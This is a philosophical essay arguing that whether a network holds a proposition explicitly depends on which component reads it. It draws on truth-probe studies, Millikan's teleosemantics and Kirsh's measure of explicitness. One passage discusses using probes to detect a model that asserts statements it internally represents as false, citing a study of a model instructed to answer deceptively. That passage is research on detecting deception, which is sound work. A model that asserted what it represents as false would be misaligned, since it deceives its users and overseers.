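# Whether a proposition is explicit in a neural network only relative to the parts that read it

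## What it means for a network to hold a proposition explicitly

A neural network turns an input into an output through many stages of arithmetic. Each stage produces a list of numbers called an activation, and researchers study these lists to find out what information the network has about its input. One of their main tools is the probe, a small classifier trained on activations to see what it can predict from them. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, gave several language models short statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false, and trained probes to tell which were true. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which passes its input through 32 layers, the probes were nearly perfect on statements of this form from the fourth layer on.

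So the activation carries the information that the statement is true, in the sense that a classifier can extract it. This does not show that anything inside Llama extracts it, and Poulis and colleagues left the model's behaviour to later work. Their probe is not part of the model. They trained it afterwards on labelled examples, and removing it would not change any of the model's outputs. On the consumer-relative view, the proposition that the statement is true is explicit in the activation for the probe. It is explicit for a component of Llama only if that component takes the activation as input and can extract the proposition within a stated limit on its processing.

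A reader of an internal state is anything that takes that state as input, whether inside or outside the network. The word "consumer" comes from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who used it, roughly, for a reader whose function is to be guided by the state. The limit on processing follows David Kirsh, who measured explicitness by how much work it takes to extract the information. The answer doesn't settle whether a component must actually extract the proposition or only be able to.

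What a probe can extract from a model can differ greatly from what the model responds to. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe for the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They broke the model's activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large stock. They ranked the 16,384 directions by how heavily the probe weights them, and again by how strongly the model's True/False answer responds to them. Twelve directions were in the top hundred of both rankings. Removing shared directions flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, while removing equally many that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%. The result comes from one model instructed to answer deceptively, and an overlap of 12 is still far more than chance would give (less than one). But it shows that a probe's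 success does not prove that the model responds to the same thing.

### Explicit, implicit and tacit

In "Styles of Mental Representation" (1982), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways for a system to represent something, which Spitzer (2016) illustrates in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*. A system represents something explicitly if it physically stores an item with that content and can interpret and use the item. The written word "cat" explicitly represents a cat to someone who reads English. A system implicitly represents whatever its explicit representations logically imply. If it stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears", it implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if it has never derived the conclusion. A system represents something tacitly through the way it is built. A pocket calculator answers 4 to 2 + 2 without looking up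 a stored rule, because engineers designed its circuits to behave as the rules of arithmetic require.

Spitzer contrasts this with a calculator that works from a lookup table, which would represent its sums explicitly because it would consult the entries. The two calculators might give the same answer to every question, so to tell whether a representation is explicit, one has to know what the system does with the stored item as well as how it behaves outwardly.

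Dennett's definition, as Spitzer gives it, requires that the system be able to interpret and use the item, so it already assumes a reader but doesn't specify which one. This causes no trouble for a word on a page, where the reader is a person. But a large network has hundreds of components, and "the system can use it" might mean that one of them can or that all of them can. It is also unclear where explicit ends and implicit begins. Anyone with an atlas can work out that the sentence "The city of Paris is in France" is true, so in a loose sense the information is in the input before the network processes it. Without a limit on how much work and outside knowledge the reader may contribute, nearly any state that preserves the input would count as explicit about whatever a clever enough reader could conclude from it.

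### Propositions and the states that carry them

A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that Paris is in France. A property, such as being a city, can be true of something but is not true or false by itself. Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that identifying the concepts in a thought is not enough to identify the thought. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active in a system, it might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

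Ordinary probing finds properties, such as whether a picture shows a cat. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues (2024) that finds propositions, such as that Greg lives in Italy. They trained one probe to find names in a text, another to find countries, and a "binding" probe to find which name goes with which country. The binding probe is needed because, if the text also puts somebody in France, a list of names and countries doesn't show who lives where. The truth probes of Poulis and colleagues are an odd case. They detect a property, truth, in a particular statement, and that the statement is true is itself a proposition, but they do not recover what the statement is about.

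Philosophers also separate the vehicle of a representation, the physical state that does the representing, from its content, what that state represents. The lines on a map are a vehicle, and the territory is their content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's post on the forum LessWrong, notes that AI researchers use "feature" for both, sometimes for a thing inside the network that weights connect to other things and sometimes for the fur or whiskers in a picture.

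A researcher can identify the vehicle correctly and still be wrong about its content. In the Llama experiments, probes trained on affirmative statements at layers 4 to 10 mislabeled almost all negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Some direction in the activations separated one group of statements from the other, but it cannot have represented truth. Marks and Tegmark (2023) had earlier suggested in *The Geometry of Truth* that probes in such cases may track "close association". Paris and France are associated whether the sentence contains "is in" or "is not in", so a probe that tracks the association will label "Paris is not in France" true. In Llama's middle layers, probes trained on affirmative statements classified the negated ones well. Replacing one reader with another does not change the vehicle, so if explicitness varies with the reader, nobody can establish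 it by inspecting the activation alone.

The last distinction is between activations, which exist only while the network processes one input, and weights, which training fixes and which stay the same across inputs. Chalmers maps this onto the distinction between occurrent and dispositional mental states. A judgment that somebody is making right now is occurrent, while the belief that Paris is the capital of France is dispositional, since a person still holds it when asleep. In a network, activations would encode occurrent attitudes and weights would encode dispositional ones. Chalmers cites Meng and colleagues (2022), who changed weights in a middle layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, without any activation having to last from one question to the next.

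The consumer-relative view applies less easily to weights than to activations. When a network runs normally, no component takes the weights as input. The weights determine what each component does to its input, so they are part of the readers more than part of what is read. In this respect they seem somewhat like the circuits of Dennett's calculator, though a person who studies the weights from outside the network also reads them.

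### The parts of a transformer, and what a probe adds

Llama and Gemma are transformers, as are most current language models. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token occupies a position. At every position the network keeps a running activation, the residual stream, which in Llama-3.1-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. It starts out as a code for the token at that position, and each layer then adds to it. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer does this to the activation $h$ at a given position:

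$$h' = h + \text{(sum of the attention heads' outputs)}, \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \text{MLP}(h')$$

Attention heads move information between positions. A head multiplies the activation at the current position by one matrix to get a short list of numbers, called the query, and multiplies the activations at this and every earlier position by a second matrix to get the keys. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and converts the results into shares that add up to one. It then multiplies the same activations by a third matrix to get the values, which hold the information each position can pass on, and adds the values, in proportion to their shares, to the residual stream at the current position. In models of this kind, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so Poulis and colleagues placed their probes on the final full stop, the only position that can have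 gathered information from every word of the statement.

An MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the activation by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the output to the residual stream. After the last layer, the output head converts the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

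This design matters to the question of readers mainly because components share the residual stream. Whatever a component writes into the stream at layer 12 becomes part of the input to every head and MLP block in later layers, and to the output head. Each of these applies its own matrices to the whole running sum, in which the contribution from layer 12 is mixed with everything other components have added. A component may therefore receive a state as input without being able to extract a given proposition from it.

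A probe is one more reader, attached from outside. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the set-up in general terms: a model $f$ produces an activation $f_l(x)$ at layer $l$ for input $x$, and researchers train a classifier $g$ to predict some label $z$ from $f_l(x)$. For a truth probe $z$ is true or false. The probes in the Llama experiments are linear, which means that $g$ computes only a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation and squashes it into a probability:

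$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot \tilde h)$$

Here $\tilde h$ is the activation minus the average activation over the training examples, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training sets the 4,096 entries of $w$. Researchers call $w$ a truth direction.

Belinkov's main complaint is that $f$ and $g$ are disconnected. Researchers train $f$ first, for its own task, and $g$'s accuracy doesn't show whether $f$ uses what $g$ finds. He cites an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) in which every example in the model's training data had the same value for some linguistic property, so the property was useless for the model's task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the activations.

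Marks and Tegmark found something similar for truth. They trained two linear probes on statements about cities, one by logistic regression and one by taking the difference between the average true and the average false activation. The two probes classified translations of Spanish words about equally well. But when Marks and Tegmark shifted the activations of LLaMA-2-13B along each probe's direction to see whether the model would label false translations as true, the difference direction had a much larger effect. It scored 0.77 and the logistic probe's direction scored 0.13, on a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 means the model is as confident as it is for a true statement.

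A probe's failure can also mislead. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes truth probes that fail even though a linear classifier could still recover the truth from the activations. The probes were trained only on examples from contexts in which the model complied with its instructions, and such examples cannot distinguish the truth from the prescribed answer.

### Why explicitness matters

Much of the interest in truth probes comes from the practical worry that a model may assert something false while having the information that it is false. Marks and Tegmark say they want techniques for determining whether a model believes a given statement. Suppose a probe classifies a statement as false and the model asserts it anyway. If the statement's falsity is explicit for the components that produce the answer, one could at least argue that the model answered against what it had worked out.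 If it is explicit only for the probe, the model may have produced the answer without using that information, and "lying" would be a poor description. The probe might still serve as an alarm, which needs only a reliable correlation, but it would not explain the answer, and shifting the activation along the probe's direction might well have no effect.

The philosophical stakes are higher, because they concern whether networks of some kinds have beliefs at all. Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining people by what they believe and want. According to Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, it assumes that beliefs meet three requirements:

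- They are functionally discrete, so that a person can gain or lose one while the rest stay put. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and nothing else.
- They are semantically interpretable. A belief has a content, and it is because of that content that general statements about believers hold, for instance that people who see a dog nearby typically come to believe that there is a dog nearby.
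- They are causally active, in producing other beliefs and in producing behaviour. A belief can also stay idle on a given occasion. Alice may have two good reasons to go to her office, to send e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and go only because of the assistant.

Ramsey and colleagues then built a toy network in which, they argued, nothing meets these requirements. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, and they trained it to judge 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Cats have gills" (false). It also accepted "Cats have legs", which was not among the 16. Every weight contributed to many of the answers. When they trained a second network on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs", it differed from the first in many places, and they could not identify any single part as the added belief. They saw no sense in asking whether the network's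 representation of one proposition rather than another had caused a given answer.

They argued that if networks of this sort correctly describe the psychology of human memory, and not merely its underlying hardware, then there are no beliefs. They took no position on whether the networks do describe it correctly.

One objection they consider is that beliefs are found in the network's activations rather than its weights. On this view, the belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of values that the toy network's four hidden units take on when it receives "Dogs have fur". They reply that people keep beliefs for years, whereas the pattern lasts only as long as the input. They also reject the idea that the belief is a lasting disposition to produce the pattern, because they cannot see how one such disposition could be active in the network while another was idle. They concede that networks like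 theirs might contain a discrete encoding that nobody has noticed, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they think critics have to show that such an encoding is likely. They do not ask whether every part of the network would have to be able to read it, or only some.

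## Millikan's producers and consumers, and the step from content to explicitness

Ramsey, Stich and Garon did not ask which parts of a network would have to be able to read a belief. Ruth Millikan had already published a theory on which a state represents something only if some other system has the function of using it. She set it out in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) and, more briefly, in the article "Biosemantics" (1989). Very roughly, a state represents whatever had to be the case for its users to succeed. Philosophers call such theories teleosemantic because they derive meaning from function. These theories are meant to explain how a physical state can be about something, and be wrong about it, without assuming a mind that already understands it.

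### Function and Normal conditions

For Millikan, a thing's function is whatever earlier things of its kind did that explains why the kind survived. Hearts pump and thump, but only the pumping kept animals alive long enough to leave descendants with hearts, so the thumping is a side effect. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes, a thing can then have a function it cannot perform. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin. A thing also doesn't have to perform its function often. Millikan, in *The Language-Thought Partnership* (2001), mentions the eye-blink reflex, which may well go off more often for harmless stimuli than for objects that would have hit the eye. Selection preserved it because it sometimes prevents an injury. Millikan also lets cultural selection confer functions, and others in this tradition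 add learning, so the theory might extend to trained networks.

A representation, on this view, always stands between two systems. The producer has the function of making the state and the consumer has the function of being guided by it. Philosophers call this the sender-receiver framework, and the idea goes back to David Lewis's work on signalling in 1969. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity*, puts the standard version of the theory into three conditions. A state of type R has the content C if and only if:

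- states of type R stand between a producer and a consumer that cooperate by means of a range of such states;
- the producer has the function of making R when C obtains;
- C is the condition, specific to R, that explains why the behaviour R prompted in past consumers succeeded.

The third condition matters most. Millikan calls such a C a Normal condition, with a capital N because she does not mean "usual". To find it, we look at past occasions when consumers, by using R, did what kept their kind in existence, and ask what had to be true on those occasions. Not everything that had to be true counts. A frog that snaps at a fly needs gravity and oxygen as well as the fly, but Millikan leaves out gravity and oxygen because they don't explain why using the signal helped the frog. In 1989 she even held that how a representation comes about is irrelevant to its content, though her later work puts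 less emphasis on the consumer.

### How a splash or a dance can be false

When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive. The beaver that slaps is the producer and the ones that dive are the consumers. Diving has helped beavers survive only when there was danger about, and at other times it just interrupted their feeding. So the splash means, roughly, that there is danger here now. If a beaver splashes at a falling branch, the others still dive, but the splash is false because the condition that made diving useful in the past is missing. David Papineau, who developed a similar theory at about the same time, treats the alarm calls of vervet monkeys in the same way in *Teleosemantics* (2016), where the behaviour of the monkeys that hear a call determines when it is true.

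False splashes can even outnumber true ones. Suppose a beaver always loses one unit of food by diving but saves the equivalent of a hundred when a predator is near. Diving then benefits the beaver on average if more than one splash in a hundred is a true alarm. Fred Dretske's rival theory is stricter. It starts from what a state indicates, and a state indicates a condition only if the condition's probability given the state is one. A splash that was right one time in fifty would therefore not indicate a predator.

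The only thing about a splash that matters to other beavers is when and where it occurs. A honeybee's dance varies in more ways. A forager that has found food runs in a straight line while waggling her body, and the angle of the run from the vertical matches the angle between the sun and the food. The number of waggles goes with the distance. If one treats that relation as proportional, which is a simplification, the mapping rule is

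$$(\theta, n) \;\mapsto\; \text{nectar at angle } \theta \text{ from the sun, at distance } kn$$

where $\theta$ is the angle of the run, $n$ the number of waggles and $k$ the distance that one waggle stands for. Suppose a bee dances at 40 degrees to the right when the flowers are 40 degrees to the left. Her followers fly off and find nothing. There is another rule, with left and right exchanged, under which her dance comes out true, but it doesn't save the dance, because past followers did not find nectar by flying according to that rule. Mann and Pain make the general point against critics who think that teleosemantics has only correlations to work with. Correlations between a state and the world are plentiful, whereas the mapping that counts is the one that the system has the function of preserving.

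The rule also covers new dances. Artiga imagines dance no. 879, which no bee has ever performed. That dance has no past successes, so his second and third conditions, read strictly, give it no content. The usual answer is that selection favoured a mechanism that produces a whole range of dances according to a rule, and that this rule gives each dance a content, even if no bee has performed it yet.

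### What the theory does not settle

Millikan's conditions determine what the dance represents, but not how explicit that content is. Suppose bees had evolved to scramble their dances, so that followers had to do a long calculation before they flew. As long as the calculation led them to nectar often enough, the scrambled dance would meet Millikan's conditions as well as the real one does. But it would be much less explicit by Kirsh's standard, which is how much work it takes to extract the content.

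Millikan's idea of articulation comes closer to the question. In *Some Different Ways to Think* (reposted online in 2008), she points out that the bee's dance has no element for nectar, the hive or the sun, though we have to mention all three to describe the dance in English. Nobody could alter a dance to make it about something other than nectar, or to give a direction relative to a tree, and bees have no dance for the absence of nectar. The sentence "The nectar is 40 degrees to the right of the sun" has replaceable parts and a negation. The sentence and the dance map onto the same state of affairs but divide it up differently, so Millikan holds that a full description of a representation must give its articulation as well as what it maps onto.

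One might say, then, that the dance is explicit about an angle and a distance and only tacit about the sun. Millikan draws a similar contrast in "On Mentalese Orthography" (1993), her study of what a language inside the head would have to be like. In his reply, *Back from the Drawing Board* (1993), Dennett quotes her on creatures that rely heavily on "tacitly presupposed information" when they draw inferences. She says that anyone reconstructing such an inference logically would have to make the tacit content explicit. Dennett agrees, and adds that the mechanism that draws the inference need not make it explicit.

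### From consumer-fixed content to consumer-relative explicitness

Millikan's theory suggests an argument for the consumer-relative view, though its form here is a reconstruction. The first two premises are hers, and the third comes from the idea that explicitness is a matter of extraction.

1. What a state represents depends on its consumers, since it is the condition they have needed in order to succeed.
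2. Which states count as instances of the same sign, and which of their features matter, also depends on consumers: on what they respond to or have the function of responding to.
3. Whether a content is explicit in a state for a consumer depends on whether that consumer can extract it, within a stated limit on processing, from the features it responds to.
4. Two consumers can take in the same state and respond to different features of it, so that one can extract a given content and the other cannot.
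5. So the same content can be explicit in the same state for one consumer and not for another.

The second premise is the least obvious. Millikan defends it in *Images of Identity* (1997), where she asks how a mind marks two of its representations as being of the same thing. P. F. Strawson pictured a person's knowledge as a map with one dot for each known individual and lines from the dots for what the person knows about them. Somebody who learns that Cicero is Tully rubs out one dot and moves its lines to the other. A mind might instead repeat the same mental word, as written sentences repeat a name. Neuroscientists have also suggested that neurons that respond to the same object fire in synchrony, and they have found such synchrony in cats and monkeys.

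Suppose a neuroscientist finds that all the cells in one synchronous group respond to a single object. Millikan argues that this doesn't show that synchrony is the brain's marker of sameness, because the synchrony may be a by-product that affects nothing else. Similarly, black clouds carry the information that it will rain, but the sky doesn't think it will rain. A feature marks sameness only if the brain uses it to control which information to combine. For example, someone who believes that A is smaller than B and that C is smaller than D can conclude that A is smaller than D only if she also takes B and C to be the same thing. The marker is whatever governs such steps. Millikan's argument about neurons is close to Belinkov's complaint about probes, and came more than twenty years earlier.

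Millikan then makes the same point about mental words, by comparing them with spoken ones. "Schedule" is the same word whether English speakers begin it with "sk" or "sh", but "skin" and "shin" are different words. This difference comes from speakers' practice rather than from the sounds. Mental words have no public conventions, so she concludes that two tokens are the same mental word if the mind or brain that has them treats them as the same.

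Because minds make mistakes, Millikan counts whatever the cognitive systems read as marking sameness, "or what they are designed to read" that way. This qualification creates a gap in the argument, because premises 1 and 2 concern what consumers are for, while premises 3 and 4 concern what they can do. A deaf beaver still has the function of diving at a splash, and the splash still means danger, but the beaver can't extract anything from it. Since content depends on a consumer's function and explicitness depends on its capacity, a signal can have content for a consumer without being explicit to it.

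*Formats of representation in large language models* (Fintan Mallory, 2026) distinguishes the medium of a representation from its format, a distinction that fits the second premise and applies directly to networks. The medium depends on how many dimensions of variation are available, while the format depends on which of these dimensions the system's operations are sensitive to when they use the medium to represent something. Mallory observes that one can add dimensions to a medium without adding any operation that uses them. The 4,096 dimensions of Llama's residual stream belong to the medium, and their number does not determine which variations affect any later component.

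A toy case shows how much depends on the operations. Let a state consist of two numbers, $x$ and $y$, each of them either 1 or −1, and let $p$ be a proposition that is true exactly when the two numbers are equal. One reader multiplies them. The product is 1 when $p$ is true and −1 when it is false, so this reader extracts $p$ in a single step. Another reader can only form a weighted sum $ax + by + c$ and answer "true" if the sum is positive. To be right about the two true cases, $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, it needs

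$$a + b + c > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -a - b + c > 0,$$

and adding these gives $2c > 0$. To be right about the two false cases, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, it needs

$$a - b + c \le 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -a + b + c \le 0,$$

which gives $2c \le 0$. No choice of weights satisfies both demands, so the second reader cannot extract $p$ however long anyone trains it, even though the state settles whether $p$ is true. Mallory thinks something similar explains part of the power of attention heads. They multiply activations together, and so make relations between activations available to the rest of the computation.

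### Could format be intrinsic all the same?

Someone could accept that consumers determine content but deny that they determine format. The city a map represents may depend on how people use it, but the distance between the lines on the paper does not. By analogy, a content would be explicit in a state if the state has a separate part or dimension for it, and implicit otherwise. In the toy case, $x$ and $y$ would be explicit and $p$ implicit, regardless of the reader.

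But whether something has "a separate dimension" depends on how one describes the state. The same four states can be written as pairs $(x, z)$, where $z = xy$, without losing any information, since $y = xz$. In this description $p$ has a dimension to itself and $y$ has none. Physical facts may favour one description, for instance if $x$ and $y$ are the voltages on two wires and no third wire carries their product. Such facts are harder to find in a transformer, because the matrices through which components read the residual stream mix its entries, so a direction that runs across thousands of entries can be as easy to read as a single entry. A defender of intrinsic format would have to say what privileges one set of dimensions. The natural answer is that the components respond to those dimensions, but a defender who gives it abandons the claim that format is intrinsic.

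A better fallback is to let the producer fix the format. The angle of the bee's dance varies with the direction of the food because the dancer makes it vary, and it would still do so if every follower lost the ability to use it. Mallory allows for this by saying that a system of states can have "analogue structure", in which differences between the states parallel differences between the things represented, even if no operation exploits the parallel. He speaks of structural representation only when some operation does. So part of what people mean by "format" need not depend on a consumer. That part is still relative to something outside the state, though, and it leaves open whether any component can extract the information.

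Millikan's reasoning about content has a similar gap. She argued in 1989 that since a thing is a representation only if something uses it as one, its use must also determine its content. Otherwise a thing could be a representation without representing anything in particular, which would be nonsense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this doesn't follow. On Dretske's theory, a representation must meet one requirement about what it indicates, which determines its content, and another about the behaviour it causes. Someone who believes format is intrinsic could likewise say that a content is explicit when the state has the right structure and some consumer. Premise 1 alone therefore can't establish the conclusion.

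The argument does not need premise 1. If explicitness is a matter of extraction, something has to do the extracting, and premises 3 and 4 imply the conclusion regardless of what determines content. A philosopher who thinks that a state represents its usual cause could accept both premises. Premise 2 helps explain why premise 4 is true, but the toy case supports premise 4 without any theory of content.

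Millikan's theory adds a way to distinguish some readers from the rest. Most readers can perform their function whether or not a state is true, but a consumer fails at its function when the state doesn't match the world. But not all of her consumers take the state as input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that one consumer of the frog's visual signal might be its digestive system, which gets food only when the signal maps onto food. The digestive system never receives the signal, so no content can be explicit in the signal for it. The argument holds only for consumers that are also readers, such as the system that aims the tongue. Even with that restriction, the theory may count too many systems as consumers.

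### Shea's input condition

Objections to premise 1 affect which states represent anything and what they represent, but they don't undermine the relativity of explicitness, which doesn't depend on that premise.

Shea's *Consumers Need Information* (2007) develops an objection that Peter Godfrey-Smith raised briefly in 1996. Suppose we explain John's success in getting a beer by his true belief that there was one in the fridge. Millikan's theory defines a belief as true when the condition that explains the success of the behaviour it prompts is met. So explaining John's success by the truth of his belief is a bit like explaining why a pill puts people to sleep by citing its power to put people to sleep. Shea grants that the explanation rules out luck and outside help, but he finds it thin.

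His remedy is to add a condition on the input side. A state of type R must also carry correlational information about C, which means that within some region, and for a common natural reason,

$$P(C \mid R) > P(C \mid \text{not } R),$$

and the fact that it carried this information must be part of the evolutionary explanation of why the system exists. The beaver's splash would qualify if, say, danger were present on 2% of the occasions when a beaver splashes and on 0.1% of the others. This is far weaker than Dretske's requirement of certainty.

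Millikan replied in the same journal issue that the truth of the representations behind a behaviour can explain its success without reference to natural information. She thinks simple representational systems rely on a kind of natural information she calls locally recurrent, but she does not include it in her definition of content. Artiga also sides with the standard theory. He argues that its defenders can satisfactorily answer the charge of circularity, and that if the theory were circular, Shea's version probably would be too.

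Shea's and Millikan's accounts will seldom disagree about cases like the beaver's. If a splash had nothing to do with danger, diving in response to it would bring no more benefit than diving at random, so a signal that has helped its consumers in this way will normally have carried the information Shea requires. The difference matters more for interpreting experiments on networks. On Shea's account, the correlation a successful probe finds is direct evidence that a state meets one of the conditions for representing. On Millikan's, it shows at most that the state could have served a consumer, which researchers would still have to find.

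A second dispute is over whether the producer has to cooperate. Millikan requires producer and consumer to have adapted to each other. Stegmann, in *A Consumer-Based Teleosemantics for Animal Signals* (2009), objects that many animal signals lack such cooperation, although ethologists routinely credit them with content. He proposes that consumers alone confer content. If he is right, a reader could be a consumer of a state even if nothing produced that state for the reader's benefit.

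### Neander's alternative, and what a reader extracts

Karen Neander, unlike Millikan, ties content to the producer. On her theory, a state represents C if it has the function of being a response to C, where C is among its causes. A frog will shoot out its tongue at anything suitably small, dark and moving. According to Millikan, the signal from the frog's eye represents frog food, because only food has benefited the frog. According to Neander, it represents something small, dark and moving, because the visual system has the function of responding to that. She argues that mainstream theories of vision need contents of her kind. According to those theories, a visual system represents an object's visible surface before anything hidden, such as whether the object is nutritious, whereas Millikan's theory can leave out the visible features altogether.

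Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu (1992) makes the same complaint more vivid. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a brain state, B, that occurs in response to red. They enjoy it, and every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise. The mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, B represents the absence of snorf rather than red, even in kimu that have never seen a snorf and wouldn't recognise one. Pietroski adds a test in which a red flag is planted in a crowd of snorf, and the kimu eagerly join them.

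Millikan accepts the consequence, answering that the properties a state represents need not be the ones that cause it. Otherwise, she argues, no tortoise could represent food as food, because being nutritious has no look of its own. Carolyn Price defends her by arguing that wanting to avoid predators is a better reason to climb a hill than wanting to look at something red. That argument seems weak, since people often climb hills to see the sunrise, and it doesn't explain the kimu's behaviour around the red flag. Although it draws heavily on Millikan, the forthcoming paper *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication* sides with Pietroski and Neander on this point, because contents tied only to benefits do not match what ethologists find animals can recognise.

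Neander's theory has its own difficulty, which is to explain why the frog's signal doesn't represent small dark patches on the retina, since the visual system also has the function of responding to those. She answers that the system responds to the retinal patch as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round. It is doubtful whether Millikan's theory excludes the patch either. She can give the simpler answer that frogs were fed by the objects they caught and not by retinal patches, but a suitable patch was also present on every past occasion when the signal led to a meal, because a frog can't normally catch what it can't see.

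This dispute doesn't undermine the claim that explicitness is relative, but it changes which proposition we should ask about. The system that aims the frog's tongue receives a signal and sends the tongue out at a certain angle. If Millikan is right, the system has extracted, with very little computation, that there is food over there. If Neander is right, it has extracted that something small, dark and moving is over there. The processing is the same in both cases, so measuring it couldn't show which of them is right. Millikan doubts that any English sentence has exactly the content of the frog's signal. As Dennett reports, she claims only that we can construct English sentences that imply it. Llama's early layers pose a similar problem, because on affirmative statements a component that acted on truth would mostly behave like one that acted on close association.

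## Explicitness as the work a reader must do

Extracting a proposition from a state takes work, and whether the proposition counts as explicit depends on how much work is acceptable. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh built his article "When Is Information Explicitly Represented?" (1990) around this idea. He thought people had modelled explicitness too closely on printed words. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, lists the four properties Kirsh found in printed words. A printed word has a definite location, it keeps its meaning when it moves to another context, that meaning is determinate, and anyone who knows the language can get at it directly. A state in a brain or a network may have some of these properties without the others, and Kirsh gave the most weight to how quickly a system can get at the information and use it.

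In 2009 he restated the proposal as a measure. How explicitly a representation encodes information for a creature depends on how much the creature must compute to extract it. For most people, the numeral "5" encodes the number five very explicitly, and "the fifth root of 3125" encodes it less explicitly. A creature that tries 2, 3, 4 and 5 in turn, raising each to the fifth power by repeated multiplication, needs 16 multiplications to find the root. The seventeenth root of 762,939,453,125 is also 5, but finding it the same way takes 64 multiplications.

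But a creature that has memorised the powers of 5 up to the seventeenth may only have to look the answer up. The expression is the same for both creatures, so the difference in explicitness comes from them. Kirsh makes a similar point about format. Human vision processes complicated patterns in parallel, so the same content might be explicit for someone who sees a picture and much less so for someone who reads a description. Practice matters too, since an expert wine taster grasps at once what a novice can't.

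Kirsh's measure counts only the work done at the time of reading. It leaves out the work of computing the powers of 5 before the creature memorised them. It also leaves out the training of a probe, which may take thousands of labelled statements, and counts only the one weighted sum that the trained probe needs to classify a new statement.

### Hadley, Clark and Steiner

Kirsh also proposed a cut-off in 1990, under which information is explicit only if the reader can extract it in constant time, meaning a time that doesn't grow with the size of what it reads. Robert Hadley objected in 1995 that this is far too strict, because it would exclude virtually every sentence of natural language. Presumably this is because longer sentences take longer to understand. "Dogs have fur" is about as clear a case of explicit representation as there is, so a definition that excludes it seems to define something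 other than explicitness. Some sentences should still be excluded. Kirsh's example is "Police police police police police", which is grammatical and means that police whom other police police themselves police police. Most people can't extract that meaning without help.

Hadley also rejected Kirsh's claim that the ordinary use of "explicit" and "implicit" is inconsistent, and offered definitions meant to preserve the clear cases. His objection is stronger against the cut-off than against the measure. If explicitness comes in degrees, "Dogs have fur" can be a little less explicit than a single word and far more explicit than the sentence about police.

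The dispute had a background in cognitive science, where classicists held that thinking operates on symbols in an inner code, while connectionists pointed to neural networks that seemed to have no such symbols. Clark (1992), in *The Presence of a Symbol*, thought that neither side understood codes well enough because both misjudged the role of processing. Drawing partly on Kirsh, he argued that one can't determine whether a system contains a structured code without considering what its processes do with the code. Steiner reports that Clark judged explicitness by how easily a system can use the information and in how many different ways. Dennett's definition left unclear whether one part of a system or every part must be able to use a stored item. On Clark's view, explicitness is a matter of degree, and content that many processes can use is more explicit than content that only one can use.

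Steiner thinks Clark's account mistakenly describes the abilities of the system instead of the vehicle. Some systems in the brain, such as parts of early vision, seem not to share their information with the rest of the mind. Their states have effects and a distinct physical form, but Clark's account makes them inexplicit because the rest of the mind can't use them. The account also counts knowledge stored in a network's connection weights as explicit if the network can easily use it, although nothing in the current activity carries it. Steiner objects that such knowledge is accessible but isn't being accessed.

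His own definition again depends on the vehicle. A content $p$ is explicit in a system at a time if and only if there is a distinct physical structure whose occurrence at that time has the function of carrying $p$. The structure needn't have clear spatial boundaries, and it can share parts with structures that carry other contents. But it can't coincide completely with another one, so he excludes contents that share all their weights. Martínez and Ezquerro (1998), in *Explicitness With Psychological Ground*, had looked for a compromise that kept a requirement on structure but treated explicitness as a matter of degree.

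Neither of Steiner's cases is a problem if explicitness is relative to a component. A state that only the visual system can use is explicit for the components of the visual system that read it, but not for others. Weights are not explicit, because no component takes them as input when the network runs. His distinction between accessible and accessed still holds, since a component may be able to extract a proposition from an activation but never do so.

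Steiner's definition also ignores how much work a reader must do to extract a content. A system could encrypt its beliefs and store each one in a separate place. Each stored item would have the function of carrying one belief, so it would meet his definition, but hardly any process could extract the belief without the key. Steiner could reply that he set out to define when a content is present, not when it is available. That is a legitimate question, but availability is what matters for deciding whether a network's answer drew on what its activations carry.

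### From creatures to components

Kirsh's creature C can also be a part of a creature or a part of a network, but his unit of work then needs to change. An MLP block performs the same number of multiplications and additions on every activation it receives, so it always finishes in constant time, and counting its steps can't separate the propositions it can extract from those it can't. It is more useful to ask which functions of its input a component can compute, and information theory offers a way to quantify this.

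Claude Shannon's theory measures uncertainty by entropy. If $Y$ is something unknown, such as whether a statement is true, its entropy in bits is

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\,\log_2 p(y).$$

A proposition that is as likely to be true as false has an entropy of 1 bit. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains, on average, once $X$ is known, and the mutual information is the difference:

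$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

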